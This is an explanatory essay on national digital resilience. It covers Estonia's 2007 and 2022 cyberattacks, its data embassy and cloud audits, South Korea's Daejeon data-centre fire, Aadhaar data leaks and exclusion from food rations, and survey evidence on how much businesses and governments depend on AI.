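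The police announced the change more than two months ahead, whereas in 2017 they gave about a day's notice of the final date. No update will fix the cards this time, and holders cannot get a new digi-ID because the police stopped issuing them in May 2025. In June 2018 the police had suggested the digi-ID as a temporary replacement for ID cards they had just cancelled. They now advise digi-ID users to return to the ID card or use Smart-ID or Mobile-ID, and e-residents to use Smart-ID or apply early for a new document.

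## What happens when a state's online services go down?

People can lose access to online services even when their identity system hasn't been compromised. Estonia's ID cards worked throughout the cyberattacks of spring 2007, but a card is no use for online banking when the bank's website is down. In September 2025, a fire in the South Korean city of Daejeon stopped hundreds of government services, including mobile ID, although nobody had forged or stolen an identity.

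### Three weeks of flooding in 2007

In late April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet-era war memorial, a bronze soldier, out of central Tallinn. Many in the country's Russian minority saw it as honouring the victory over Nazi Germany, while many Estonians saw it as a symbol of the Soviet occupation. Riots broke out and one person died. Carmichael recounts that the websites of the government, politicians, banks and news media then came under attack for three weeks.

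The attackers used distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which a large number of computers, many of them hijacked, send a website so many requests that it has no capacity left for real visitors. This doesn't require breaking into the site, which usually recovers with its data intact once the traffic stops.

The attacks peaked on 9 May, when Russia celebrates its victory in the Second World War. Hansapank, then Estonia's largest bank, lost its online service for an hour or two at a time on 9 and 10 May and estimated the damage at $1 million or more. Government sites were intermittently unavailable over a longer period.

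The banks and newspapers mostly coped by refusing foreign traffic. Most of the attack traffic came from abroad, so they could keep serving their customers, most of whom were in Estonia. Meanwhile, Estonia's computer emergency team, set up only the year before, asked network operators in other countries to block the traffic closer to its source.

Blocking foreign traffic kept Estonians abroad from getting into their accounts, and the newspaper Postimees cut off its foreign readers in the weeks when the rest of the world most wanted to know what was happening in Tallinn. Blocking worked only because the servers and most of their users were in the same small country.

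### How bad was it, and who did it?

Accounts of the severity differ widely. Worldcrunch's *How Estonia became the front line for global cyber war defense* describes the country as paralysed and tells of a resident who couldn't reach her online bank account for weeks. That is hard to reconcile with bank outages of a few hours. She may have been trying from an address that her bank had blocked, or she may have misremembered how long the problem lasted. One person's recollection is weak evidence of how long a bank was down, though it does help show how the attacks felt.

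The attacks were technically modest. Arbor Networks, an American company that monitored the traffic, counted 128 separate attacks, most of them shorter than an hour. The largest reached about 90 megabits per second, less than many home connections carry today. Mike Witt, then deputy director of the US government's computer emergency team, said the attacks crippled the Estonian government but were not large from a technical standpoint, according to an article reposted by The Living Library. An attack that would barely have affected a large country could overwhelm a small one with little spare capacity.

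It is still partly unclear who was responsible for the attack. Estonian ministers accused the Kremlin at the time, and Worldcrunch calls the attack state-backed. The Russian government denied involvement and refused to cooperate with the investigation. The Living Library's article also quotes a retort that Estonia's claims of direct Russian government involvement were "empty words, not supported by technical data". Later in 2007, Estonia's defence minister conceded that he could not say for certain that Russian agencies had managed the attacks.

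An Estonian court convicted only one person, a student in Tallinn, whom it fined in 2008 for attacking the website of the prime minister's party. In 2009 an activist in Nashi, a pro-Kremlin youth movement, said that he and his friends had taken part. This doesn't settle whether anyone in the Russian state ordered the attacks. Instructions for joining in circulated on Russian-language forums, so some people could take part without being ordered to. Russia's refusal to help is suspicious, but it also removed the best chance of finding out whether there was an order.

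### What changed, and the attacks of 2022

Estonia wrote cybersecurity laws and set up cybersecurity institutions before most other countries did, according to Carmichael. It adopted a national cybersecurity strategy in 2008, the year NATO opened its cyber defence research centre in Tallinn. Volunteers from private companies formed a cyber unit within the national defence league, which gave the state a formal way to call on the kind of people who had helped informally in 2007.

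After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Estonia and its Baltic neighbours faced DDoS attacks through much of that year. In August the Estonian government removed another Soviet monument, a tank near the border city of Narva. A day later, Estonia faced a wave of attacks that Luukas Ilves, then the government's chief information officer, called the most extensive since 2007. Killnet, a pro-Russian hacking group, claimed responsibility. Ilves said the websites had stayed up apart from a few brief and minor interruptions, and that most people in Estonia had not noticed.

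Ilves was judging his own side's work, but an hours-long outage at a bank or ministry is hard to hide, and nobody reported anything like May 2007. Estonia had become much better at absorbing floods of traffic. It had also come to depend more on its online services, so an attack that did get through would have done more harm.

### If the connections themselves fail

A flood temporarily blocks access to a service, whereas cutting cables would block every service at once. In January 2026, Estonia's National Audit Office (Riigikontroll) published an audit of what would still work if cables were cut.

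The National Audit Office of Estonia noted that the country's international connections are duplicated, so operators can switch traffic to another submarine or land cable when one breaks. Nobody has yet damaged connections inside the country. The auditors based their scenario on Ukraine, where attacks on networks have been part of the war.

In a data outage, the Emergency Response Centre, which handles emergency calls, would have to work on paper. According to Riigikontroll's *Riigi teenuste toimimine andmeside katkemise korral* (2026), the full report on state services during such an outage, staff would write down each event and do by other means the steps that software normally automates. Every call would take longer. Dispatchers would also have trouble reaching crews on the road, because the channels they usually use need a data connection. The centre has rehearsed software failures but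 never the loss of its data connection.

The authorities could still broadcast warnings on Vikerraadio, a public radio station, but in a complete outage they could not send location-based text messages to phones. The crisis hotline would work only as long as the mobile phone network did. Since 2025, the Government Office has been able to run the national crisis website from a cloud in Estonia or abroad, which helps if a data centre fails, but people would still need internet access to read it.

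So the fallbacks exist, but some of them are slow, and staff haven't practised using the most basic one.

### The fire in Daejeon

South Korea's government keeps many of its systems in a few data centres run by the National Information Resources Service. On the evening of 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in the Daejeon centre while workers were moving backup batteries away from the servers. The fire burned for most of a day. Operators switched off all the equipment in the building to protect it, and the interior ministry announced that 647 systems had stopped. The ministry later corrected the number to 709. Its first count was wrong because the system that held the inventory had also gone down.

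The fire had destroyed 96 systems outright. The others had stopped because they shared a building, its power and its cooling with those 96.

The services that stopped included the main government portal, the post office's parcel and banking systems, the petitions site and the system that helps ambulance and fire crews locate callers. Mobile ID also stopped because its servers were off, though the credentials on people's phones were still genuine. The government told travellers to bring a physical card to the airport. Families arranging a funeral had to ring crematoria one by one because the national booking site was down.

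Officials restored the most heavily used services first. Post office banking and mobile ID were back within about three days, although for a time people could not get a new mobile ID. By 9 October, almost two weeks after the fire, only 193 of the 709 systems (27%) were running. The ministry restored nearly nine in ten by the end of October and most of the rest in November. A few systems were too badly damaged to rebuild on site and had to be moved to another government centre in Daegu.

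The order of repair seems sensible. It also makes the number of restored systems a poor measure of the harm, because a few services accounted for most of the public's use, and those were down for days.

The fire permanently destroyed 858 terabytes of data in G-Drive, an online store for civil servants' working files that had no copy anywhere else. About 125,000 officials used it, roughly a sixth of the civil service. The ministry said the store was too large and its equipment too slow for the usual backups. The government had encouraged officials to save their work there instead of on their office computers, and the Ministry of Personnel Management lost the most because it had followed that advice completely. Staff pieced together what they could from emails, printouts and files still on their own machines. Formally approved documents survived in a separate system.

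Most of the other systems had backups, but few had a second site that could take over. A backup preserves the data, but restoring the service also takes servers, network equipment and engineers. In Daejeon, hundreds of systems needed engineers and cleaned or replacement equipment at the same time.

South Korea had two warnings before the Daejeon centre burned. In October 2022, a fire at a private data centre stopped KakaoTalk, the country's dominant messaging app. The head of the National Information Resources Service said afterwards that the government's own systems could recover from a disaster within three hours. In November 2023, a faulty piece of network equipment took government services offline for days. A dedicated backup centre in the city of Gongju had been planned for more than a decade but had still not opened by the time of the Daejeon fire.

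### A copy of the state in Luxembourg

Estonia began moving copies of its records abroad well before the Daejeon fire, mainly because it feared invasion. In 2017 Marten Kaevats, a digital adviser to the government, announced that a "data embassy" holding backups of all critical data would open in Luxembourg on 1 January 2018 (Euronews, 2017). He was answering Manuel Correia, a professor at the University of Porto, who had argued that putting so much online made Estonia vulnerable to attack. Kaevats replied that Estonia stored its data in many separate places. That protects against losing or leaking everything at once, but it helps less if an army occupies all of them.

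Estonia's servers sit in a data centre in Luxembourg under an unusual legal arrangement. They have protection and immunity like an ordinary embassy's under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, and Luxembourg's officials may not access the data. "We wanted to be sure that the control is in our hands," Mikk Lellsaar, who headed the state cloud department at Estonia's economy ministry, said in DW's *World's first 'data embassy'*.

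Others have copied the idea for different reasons. In 2019, Monaco was preparing its own data embassy in Luxembourg, according to Euronews (2019). Monaco covers about three quarters of a square mile, so anything that destroyed its servers would probably also destroy a backup elsewhere in the principality. Daejeon had the same problem on a smaller scale, because the only copy of G-Drive was inside the building that burned.

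A stored copy of the land register would let Estonia prove who owned what after a war, but people could sell a flat during the war only if the registry's software also ran abroad and had been tested there. Estonia's aim has therefore shifted from keeping copies to running services. Tõnu Grünberg, a former ministry official who helped draw up the new strategy, said Estonia wanted to keep every critical service online whatever happened, according to nra.lv's *Igaunija veido valsts "kopiju" Krievijas okupācijas gadījumā*, a Latvian summary of reporting by Politico.

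### Thirteen systems out of 122

The government's programme requires critical databases and information systems to be able to run outside Estonia by the first quarter of 2027. Riigikontroll audited the state's hosting arrangements between March and June 2026 and found so many problems that it ended the audit early, with a letter to the justice and digital affairs minister. In June, 13 of the 122 systems on the critical list could run abroad. Riigikontroll's *Märgukiri auditi „Riigiasutuste infotehnoloogia majutusteenused“ tulemuste kohta* (2026), dated 31 August, concludes that the target is out of reach. To meet it, Estonia would have to move the other 109 systems in the nine months after June, or about twelve a month.

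Some of the obstacles are ordinary. Between 18 and 20 systems need new development work before they can run in a cloud, and there are too few IT staff with the right skills. The auditors examined ten ministries' areas of government, excluding defence. In three of them, nobody knew how much hosting abroad would cost, and two had not yet decided which systems to move abroad.

The auditors' other findings are more worrying, because money alone would not fix them. Ministries have no common method for deciding what is critical, so the list of 122 may include systems that don't belong on it and omit some that do. The owners of the listed systems have not set requirements for running them abroad, such as how quickly a system must start or how often to test it. Without those requirements, even the 13 are hard to judge, since a system that needs three weeks of work by its two best engineers before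 it can run in Luxembourg would be little help in an invasion.

The ministry also has no central risk analysis. Riigikontroll expected one to cover a long outage at one data centre, a long power cut, lost data connections, a large failure at a commercial cloud company and a major cyberattack. South Korea had suffered a long outage at one data centre less than a year earlier.

The Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs takes a similar view to the auditors. Its programme, *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, proposes designating a "Minimum Viable State". The law would name the functions whose loss would endanger life, the financial system, public order or the workings of the state, and officials would rehearse a fallback for each. This would supply the definition that the list of 122 lacks, but it is a proposal, while the auditors were describing what existed.

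Riigikontroll, Estonia's National Audit Office, asked the minister to reply by 22 September. Teige (2026) reported in *Estonia's Digital Safety Net Slips* that the auditor general, Janar Holm, presented the figure of 13 out of 122 to parliament on 12 November.

### Trading one dependence for another

To be able to run the state from abroad, Estonia is using its data embassy and two American commercial clouds, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Web Services (AWS). The clouds hold data including laws, population records and the land register, according to *Эстония готовит облачную инфраструктуру для управления государством в условиях оккупации* (2026), the Russian newspaper Kommersant's summary of the same Politico report. The state also set up its own cloud in 2017, but the auditors found that agencies still use it relatively little.

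A commercial cloud contract does not provide the diplomatic immunity of a data embassy. The cloud company can have outages, as AI services do, or change its terms, and it is subject to the courts and government of its home country. Its data centres can also be attacked in war. Nighat Nighat of the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, writes in Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* that drones struck AWS data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, and airports froze, a stock market closed and businesses stalled.

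Nighat's main argument is that poorer countries now considering data embassies risk importing a familiar dependence on foreign technology under the name of sovereignty. Budnitsky goes further in *Data Embassy*, calling national sovereignty in the cloud a myth and using Estonia as his example. By contrast, the legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa argues that a state can exercise digital sovereignty outside its territory if it combines international law and technology carefully. Her paper, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026), uses the Luxembourg centre to show how.

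Rachovitsa and the critics are partly talking about different things. Rachovitsa's case rests on a treaty between two states that leaves Estonia in control of the servers. That is a good defence of the data embassy, but a much weaker defence of using Azure or AWS, where Estonia is one customer among millions. Still, the critics' objection is weaker for Estonia than for most countries. If Russia occupied Tallinn, a service that depended on Microsoft would be better than no service, and two companies plus a state cloud are harder to disable at once than one building in Daejeon.

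The emergency copy risks gradually becoming the normal service. Once an agency has paid to rebuild a system for a particular cloud, it has little reason to keep paying for a second version at home. The auditors found no rules on when an agency should choose the embassy, Azure, AWS or another cloud, so each agency decides for itself. Even if every choice is defensible, most of the state's critical systems could end up at one company without anyone deciding that they should.

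Hosting abroad would also weaken the defence that worked in 2007, which was to block foreign traffic. A bank with its servers in Tallinn could do this and keep serving people in Estonia. If the servers are in another country, people in Estonia need the international cables to reach them, and an operator who blocks foreign traffic too broadly would cut off the service. This is a reason to keep a working copy both in Estonia and abroad.

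People would also need to log in. If Estonia's certificate service went down along with the country's domestic data centres, a land register still running in Luxembourg could not verify users' identities.

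## What leaked from Aadhaar, and who was shut out when it failed?

Estonia's failures hit much of the country in the same few weeks. India's Aadhaar has mostly kept running, but organisations connected to it have exposed holders' personal data, and ration shops have turned away people whose fingerprints the system failed to match.

### Numbers on the government's own websites

Many of the early leaks did not require hacking. In March 2017, an agency that enrolled people in Aadhaar accidentally put the details of Mahendra Singh Dhoni, a former captain of India's cricket team, online. The government said this was illegal and blacklisted the agency, according to Legally India's *Is Your Aadhaar Number Confidential?*. Anyone could also find several databases of Aadhaar numbers with an ordinary web search. By April, the digital-rights group SFLC India had started a running log of the leaks, published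 as Legally India's *UIDAI / Aadhaar* (2017).

The largest exposure of that year came to light in May, when researchers at the Centre for Internet and Society, a think tank in Bengaluru, estimated that four government portals had revealed 130 to 135 million Aadhaar numbers and about 100 million bank account numbers. UIDAI, the authority that runs Aadhaar, wrote to the centre suggesting that someone must have hacked one of the sites to get the data, and asking who was involved. In November UIDAI acknowledged that about 210 government websites had displayed beneficiaries' names and addresses alongside their Aadhaar numbers. It said it had got the lists removed and that nothing had leaked from its own systems.

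Officials often had a legitimate reason to publish these lists. India's rural employment scheme, for example, had long published workers' names and wages so that villagers could spot invented workers. The mistake was adding Aadhaar numbers to the lists.

### Access for 500 rupees

On 4 January 2018 The Tribune, a Chandigarh newspaper, reported that its journalist Rachna Khaira had bought access to Aadhaar records from an anonymous seller on WhatsApp for 500 rupees (about eight dollars at the time). Within ten minutes she had a login that showed the name, address, photograph, phone number and email address behind any Aadhaar number she entered. For another 300 rupees the seller supplied software for printing the cards.

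UIDAI denied any breach. It said somebody had misused a search tool meant for officials who help people with their records, and that fingerprints and iris scans were safe. It filed a police complaint that named Khaira and her newspaper, and over the next few days the government said repeatedly that it respected press freedom. Six days after the report, UIDAI announced "virtual IDs", temporary 16-digit numbers that holders can give out instead of their Aadhaar number.

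UIDAI's explanation is plausible, since nothing in the report suggested that the login gave access to biometrics. But if the tool was working as intended, the leak happened because too many people had passwords and some were willing to sell them, not because of a bug that could be fixed.

In March 2018 the technology news site ZDNet reported that Karan Saini, a security researcher in New Delhi, had found an unprotected link to Aadhaar data. Indane, a state-owned seller of cooking gas, used the link to look up Aadhaar holders. It exposed names, Aadhaar numbers and information about linked services such as bank accounts, including those of people who were not Indane customers. ZDNet had tried for more than a month to alert the authorities. UIDAI replied that the story was untrue and that, even if it were true, the problem would lie with the utility's database and not its own.

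### Exposures since then

In October 2023 a seller on a criminal forum advertised records on 815 million Indians, more than half the population. Resecurity's *PII Belonging to Indian Citizens, Including Their Aadhaar IDs, Offered for Sale* (2023) reports that analysts had found the records on sale earlier that month and considered the data valid, but left it to investigators to establish how many people it covered. The 815 million figure is the seller's claim and deserves little weight. A government cloud service that hosts official websites also left at least hundreds of documents open to anyone for years, including some with Aadhaar numbers, passport details and vaccination records.

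In September 2025, two researchers found a flaw in the income tax department's portal while filing their own tax returns. It let any logged-in user see other people's records. Rizwan (2025) reported in *Researchers Discover ‘Worst Possible’ Data Leak On Income Tax E-Filing Portal* that the records went back five years. They included Aadhaar numbers and bank details, according to a TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *Security Bug In India's Income Tax Portal Exposed Taxpayers' Sensitive Data*. The flaw has since been fixed, but it's unclear whether anyone exploited it first.

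In the most recent large case, in July 2026, reports said that customer data from the state-owned Bank of Baroda, including Aadhaar details, was circulating on the dark web. Free Press Journal's *Bank of Baroda data leak linked to employee email breach* reports that the bank blamed one employee's compromised email account and said its core systems were untouched. Estimates of the leak's size ranged from 700 gigabytes to a terabyte, but according to CyberPeace's *The Bank of Baroda Data Breach*, nobody had independently confirmed the contents or the scale.

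### "The central database is safe"

Since 2017, UIDAI has defended itself in much the same way, saying that nobody has ever breached its central store of fingerprints and iris scans. No public evidence contradicts this.

That defence covers only UIDAI's own database. More than 600 organisations now use Aadhaar, according to IANS, and many keep their own records. The security of UIDAI's database does not help a taxpayer whose bank details leak from the tax portal. Because these organisations all file people under the same number, a criminal can also combine leaked lists, taking a phone number from one and a bank account number from another, and then call the person while posing as the bank.

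UIDAI used to say that an Aadhaar number alone was harmless. In July 2018 R. S. Sharma, who had been the authority's first director general, posted his number on Twitter and challenged people to harm him with it. They soon posted what they said were his phone number, home address and date of birth. Sharma replied that none of this did him any harm, and UIDAI said the details were already public. UIDAI then advised people not to publish their numbers.

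Fingerprints can also leak without a breach of the central database. In February 2017 UIDAI complained to the police about three companies, including Axis Bank, after noticing 397 checks made with one person's biometrics, which it suspected had been stored illegally. The following year, police in Telangana arrested a SIM card seller who had copied fingerprints from land deeds on a state website and used them to pass Aadhaar checks.

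Nobody can replace a copied fingerprint the way Estonia replaced its keys. UIDAI lets people lock their biometrics so that nobody can use them in a check, but a person who needs a fingerprint match to collect food can't leave the lock on. The authority, whose chairman, Neelkanth Mishra, described the contest with fraudsters as "a cat and mouse game", is also adding software that tries to tell a live finger or face from a copy.

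### How a failed match can stop a food ration

About 800 million Indians are entitled to cheap or free grain, usually five kilograms a person each month, which they collect from a licensed local shop. In states that require biometric checks, a household member places a finger on the dealer's machine, and the dealer can record an ordinary sale only if UIDAI confirms the match.

For a fingerprint check at a ration shop to succeed, the machine needs power and a mobile signal, UIDAI's servers must respond, somebody must have linked the right Aadhaar number to the ration card, and the fingerprint must match. If each of these five things worked 98% of the time, independently, about one attempt in ten would fail, even though fingerprint matching itself would fail only 2% of the time.

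Linking ration cards to Aadhaar numbers can do the most lasting damage. In 2017 Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, cancelled ration cards that had no Aadhaar number attached. That September Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl in the state, died after her family lost its card. Her mother and food-rights campaigners said she starved, while state officials blamed malaria.

### The Supreme Court's 0.232%

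In September 2018 India's Supreme Court ruled by four to one that the state could require Aadhaar for welfare. But the majority stopped private companies from demanding it and ended the compulsory linking of bank accounts and mobile phones to it.

On exclusion, the majority relied on a failure rate of 0.232%, a figure from the state's side of the case. The judges reasoned that abandoning Aadhaar would bring back fraud and corruption and harm the other 99.76%. They thought the state could instead find a remedy for the few whose checks failed.

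At 100 million checks a day, a 0.232% failure rate means 232,000 failures. UIDAI is preparing for 250 to 300 million checks a day, which at the same rate would mean 580,000 to 696,000 failures. Many of these checks are for banks and phone companies, so only some of the failures would affect food or pensions.

The rate looks too low for welfare. UIDAI's chief executive had told the same court in March 2018 that 12% of authentications for government services failed. The finance ministry's *Economic Survey*, published early in 2017, cited estimated failure rates of 49% for Jharkhand and 37% for Rajasthan. Part of the gap may come from counting attempts in one case and people in another. Repeated attempts are not independent, because a bricklayer whose fingertips have worn smooth will fail the third time for the same reason as the first. If they were independent, and each failed 12% of the time,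 three attempts in a row would all fail in only 0.17% of cases.

An average also doesn't show who is harmed. A rate of 0.232% could mean that one person in a hundred fails a fifth of the time and everyone else fails about once in 3,000 attempts. Most people would then find the system excellent, while a small group would struggle with it every few months. That group would include many of the old people and manual labourers who depend on the ration. An old woman who lives alone is worse off still, because no relative can scan a finger in her place.

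The ruling also relied on a second technical claim, that Aadhaar reliably stops anyone from enrolling twice. *Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look* (Banerjee, 2026) argues that the majority accepted some exclusion largely because it believed this claim. India's national auditor later found that UIDAI's figure of 99.9% accuracy for this was self-reported, and no outside body has tested the live database. The task is hard because the software has to compare each new person with everyone already enrolled, which makes about 10<sup>18</sup> pairs for 1.4 billion people. If it wrongly matched even one pair in a trillion, it would flag about a million pairs of different people as duplicates, and an honest applicant could be rejected at enrolment, before ever reaching a shop.

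### The dissent

Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, dissenting in the Supreme Court of India's *Justice K S Puttaswamy (Retd) & Anr Versus Union of India*, would have struck down the whole Aadhaar law, partly because the government had passed it as a money bill, which the upper house of parliament cannot block.

His other main reasons concerned rights. He warned that "efficiencies can compromise dignity" and said that tying welfare to data should not deepen existing inequalities. Citing the government's own failure estimates, he argued that a person's constitutional rights could not depend on the probability that a scanner would recognise their fingerprint, so a high success rate did not excuse the failures.

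The two sides disagreed partly about principle, but much of their disagreement was about what happens after a failed match. The family loses a few minutes if the dealer hands over the grain anyway, but otherwise goes without it. The majority assumed that a remedy existed or soon would, while Chandrachud gave more weight to the evidence that people were being turned away.

### The experiment in Jharkhand

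The best evidence on this comes from an experiment that was under way before the court ruled. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports a trial run with the Jharkhand government when it began to require fingerprint checks in ration shops in 2016. A lottery selected 87 of 132 sub-districts to start first, and the other 45 kept the old system as a comparison. The trial area had about 15 million beneficiaries. Surveyors asked a sample of households how much grain they had received, so the economists could compare that with the amount the state had sent out.

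The fingerprint requirement alone did not reduce grain theft. The average household got about as much grain as before, but collecting it took slightly more trouble and expense. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand, a little under a quarter of the total, received 10% less.

The effects were larger from mid-2017, when the state started using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send each shop. Any grain that a machine had not recorded as sold should still have been in the shop, so the state subtracted it from the next delivery. Many dealers no longer had it, presumably because they had sold it illegally, and some passed the shortage on to their customers. Theft fell sharply, but in the working-paper version of the study, between a fifth and a third of the cut in grain came out of genuine beneficiaries' rations.

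Over the course of the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries in Jharkhand lost access to their rations at some point, roughly one in twenty of the state's 33 million residents at the 2011 census. This figure isn't comparable with the court's 0.232%, which is a rate per check. People whose cards the state has cancelled, or whose dealers have run out of grain, may never reach the scanner, so they wouldn't be counted among failed fingerprints.

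Jean Drèze, an economist who has long studied hunger in India, and his co-authors object in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that the team's public summaries gave the impression of experimental proof that biometric checks had reduced theft. They are right about the experiment, since the randomised comparison found no reduction. Theft fell when the state changed its deliveries, and attributing the fall to that change requires assuming that nothing else important happened at the time. That assumption is reasonable, but the resulting evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison would give. Drèze and his colleagues had earlier summed up their own findings from Jharkhand as "pain without gain". Both groups agree that people were harmed but disagree about the benefits.

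An earlier trial by the same three economists suggests that the harm was avoidable. It covered 157 sub-districts and about 19 million people in Andhra Pradesh, where the state paid wages and pensions through biometric smartcards. Payments arrived faster and less money went missing. The scheme had its own database and predated Aadhaar, so, as Banerjee notes, it is not evidence for Aadhaar itself. An important difference was that officials there kept paying people who had no card.

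A check on identity also misses other kinds of theft. A dealer can verify a customer's fingerprint correctly, record five kilograms and hand over four. Thieves can divert grain from a warehouse before it reaches any shop. The government has claimed large savings from Aadhaar, but according to Banerjee, the economist Reetika Khera traced one widely quoted figure to its source and found that it mistakenly counted the total paid out as fraud prevented. Some of the names that disappeared from the rolls belonged to real people, and no independent study has cleanly separated them from the fakes.

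### What the dealer is supposed to do

In October 2017, after Santoshi Kumari's death became national news, the central government told states not to remove households from the ration rolls for lack of an Aadhaar link. UIDAI told dealers that when a match fails, they should try other members of the household, then an iris scan or a one-time code sent to a phone. If nothing works, the dealer should accept the ration card, hand over the grain and record the sale in an exception register for later inspection. The Supreme Court's majority said in 2018 that nobody entitled to a benefit should lose it because of a failed match, and that people must be able to prove their identity in other ways.

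Nobody appears to publish a national count of how often dealers use the register, so it is hard to know how well the fallback works. Dealers have an incentive to avoid it, because it brings paperwork and a risk that inspectors will suspect fraud. Telling a customer to come back tomorrow carries very little risk for the dealer, but the customer may have lost a day's wages to stand in the queue.

Newer identity checks exclude people in new ways. In April 2025 the Supreme Court ruled on petitions from acid-attack survivors and a blind man who could not complete checks that asked them to blink or take a selfie. It held that access to digital services is part of the constitutional right to life, and ordered the authorities to accept other proof that an applicant is a live person.

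### One document or two

In October 2026 India's social justice ministry made Aadhaar mandatory for a scholarship paid under PM CARES for Children, a scheme for children orphaned in the pandemic. But no child may lose the money because an Aadhaar check fails or the child has no number, according to The Indian Awaaz's *Govt makes Aadhaar mandatory for Children Scheme of PM CARES* (2026). The ministry listed documents that can be used instead, such as a birth certificate or passport.

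In November the Delhi government made Aadhaar authentication voluntary for its new citizen data platform. Hindustan Times' *Delhi government allows voter ID, driving licence for citizen services* (2026) reported that the government will also accept a voter card or driving licence, and that its IT department must tell people about these options. This duty matters because a fallback is of little use to people who don't know it exists.

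Rajiv Ranjan Singh, the minister for village councils, made a similar-sounding proposal that would have the opposite effect. On 30 October he said that Aadhaar would no longer be the basis for government schemes, because anyone could get a card made within five minutes. After protests he explained that officials would ask for the voter card as well as Aadhaar, Governance Now's *The hidden cost of voter-ID link with welfare* (2026) reports. Nobody had reported a formal order by 16 November. E. A. S. Sarma, a former finance ministry official, called the idea illegal, arguing that parliament passed the Aadhaar law specifically to deliver benefits.

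Suppose each of two documents fails one person in a hundred. Officials who accept either will turn away only the people whose documents both fail, while officials who demand both will turn away up to two people in a hundred, though probably fewer because some people's documents would both fail. The Election Commission's recent revision of the voter rolls has removed about 130 million names, and according to Governance Now many of them belonged to Muslims, women and the poor.

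## How much now depends on a few AI models?

An Indian ration dealer can't record an ordinary sale until Aadhaar confirms the customer's fingerprint. Few organisations depend on AI in that way yet. Between a fifth and nine tenths of businesses used AI in 2025 and 2026, depending on how surveys define use, but most used it to help people with work they could still do without it. The supply of AI looks more like a national identity system because it is concentrated. Three companies seem to sell most of the access to the strongest models, and one company designs most of the chips behind them.

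### What surveys count as use

The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any of their functions during the previous two weeks. A quarter say yes, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and the new wording had a large effect. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) shows that about 12% of businesses with at least 250 employees said yes in September 2025 and about 30% the following February. The change in wording makes it impossible to tell how much of that jump was new use. The share then rose to about 41% by October 2026 with the wording unchanged, which is better evidence of growth.

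Payment records give a higher figure. Ramp, which handles payments for businesses, counts a customer as a user in any month it buys an AI product. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents the result as a share of all businesses, but Ramp has data only on its own customers, who probably buy more software than most firms. The consulting firm McKinsey reports the highest figure. It counts any organisation that regularly uses AI in even one function, and 36% of its respondents work at organisations with revenue above $1 billion (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026).

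The table adds a survey of executives from *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), official EU statistics reported in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, and a poll of workers from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*.

| Who | When | What counts as use | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU businesses with 10 or more employees | 2025 | Any AI technology | 20% | The Brussels Times |
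| US businesses | Autumn 2026 | Any function, past two weeks | 25% | Lichtenberg |
| Ramp's US customers | September 2026 | Paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% | Benaich |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Published early 2026 | Executive says the firm uses AI | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
| McKinsey's respondents in 97 countries | May–June 2026 | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% | Benaich |
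| US employees | August 2026 | At work, a few times a year or more | 53% | Gallup |
| US employees | August 2026 | At work, daily | 16% | Gallup |

Gallup's 53% includes anyone who asks a chatbot for help with a speech twice a year, though such a person would hardly notice if the model disappeared. Even the executives who told Yotzov and colleagues that they used AI regularly averaged only an hour and a half of use a week.

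The Census Bureau examined how extensively businesses used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 57% of the businesses that used AI had it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it only to assist with tasks, and 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it. In most firms, then, the people who used to do the work are still there, and a day without the model would slow the business but not stop it.

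This may not last. Models have improved a lot since that winter, and Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs economists have counted 208,000 layoffs that US companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is a small number for a workforce of more than 150 million, but the effects are strongest in a few jobs, including customer service and graphic design. A company that has laid off its call centre staff can't rehire them to cover an outage of a few hours.

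Surveys can also miss dependence because respondents report only the AI they know about. The Census study found workers using AI in firms that had not formally adopted it. The doctors might not think to mention the model that their software supplier rents to write their discharge letters.

### Public bodies and the companies they rely on

The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found that 27 of 36 member countries used AI in public services and 64% used generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, for at least one purpose. A country needed only one project to be counted. The data cover 2023 and 2024 and leave out the United States and Germany. Governments most often used generative AI to help civil servants draft documents and find information.

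Estimates of how many officials use AI vary widely. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) reports a Google-sponsored survey of public servants in ten countries, in which over 70% used AI but only 18% thought their governments used it effectively. In the United States, 43% of public-sector employees used AI at least a few times a year in late 2025, and 21% used it several times a week or more, according to Makridis's *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*.

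US federal agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). They classed 445 as high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is the main basis for a decision with serious consequences. Nearly 60% of the uses with a reported stage were still pilots or had not started. More than 85% of the high-impact systems in service lacked some of the required information on risk management. As with Estonia's list of 122 critical systems, nobody can say with confidence which of these uses would matter most if lost.

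Iceland comes closer to real dependence. The OECD reports that Askur, the chatbot on Iceland's government portal, handles 90% of the messages citizens send. If it failed, the staff who handle the rest would face ten times as many messages.

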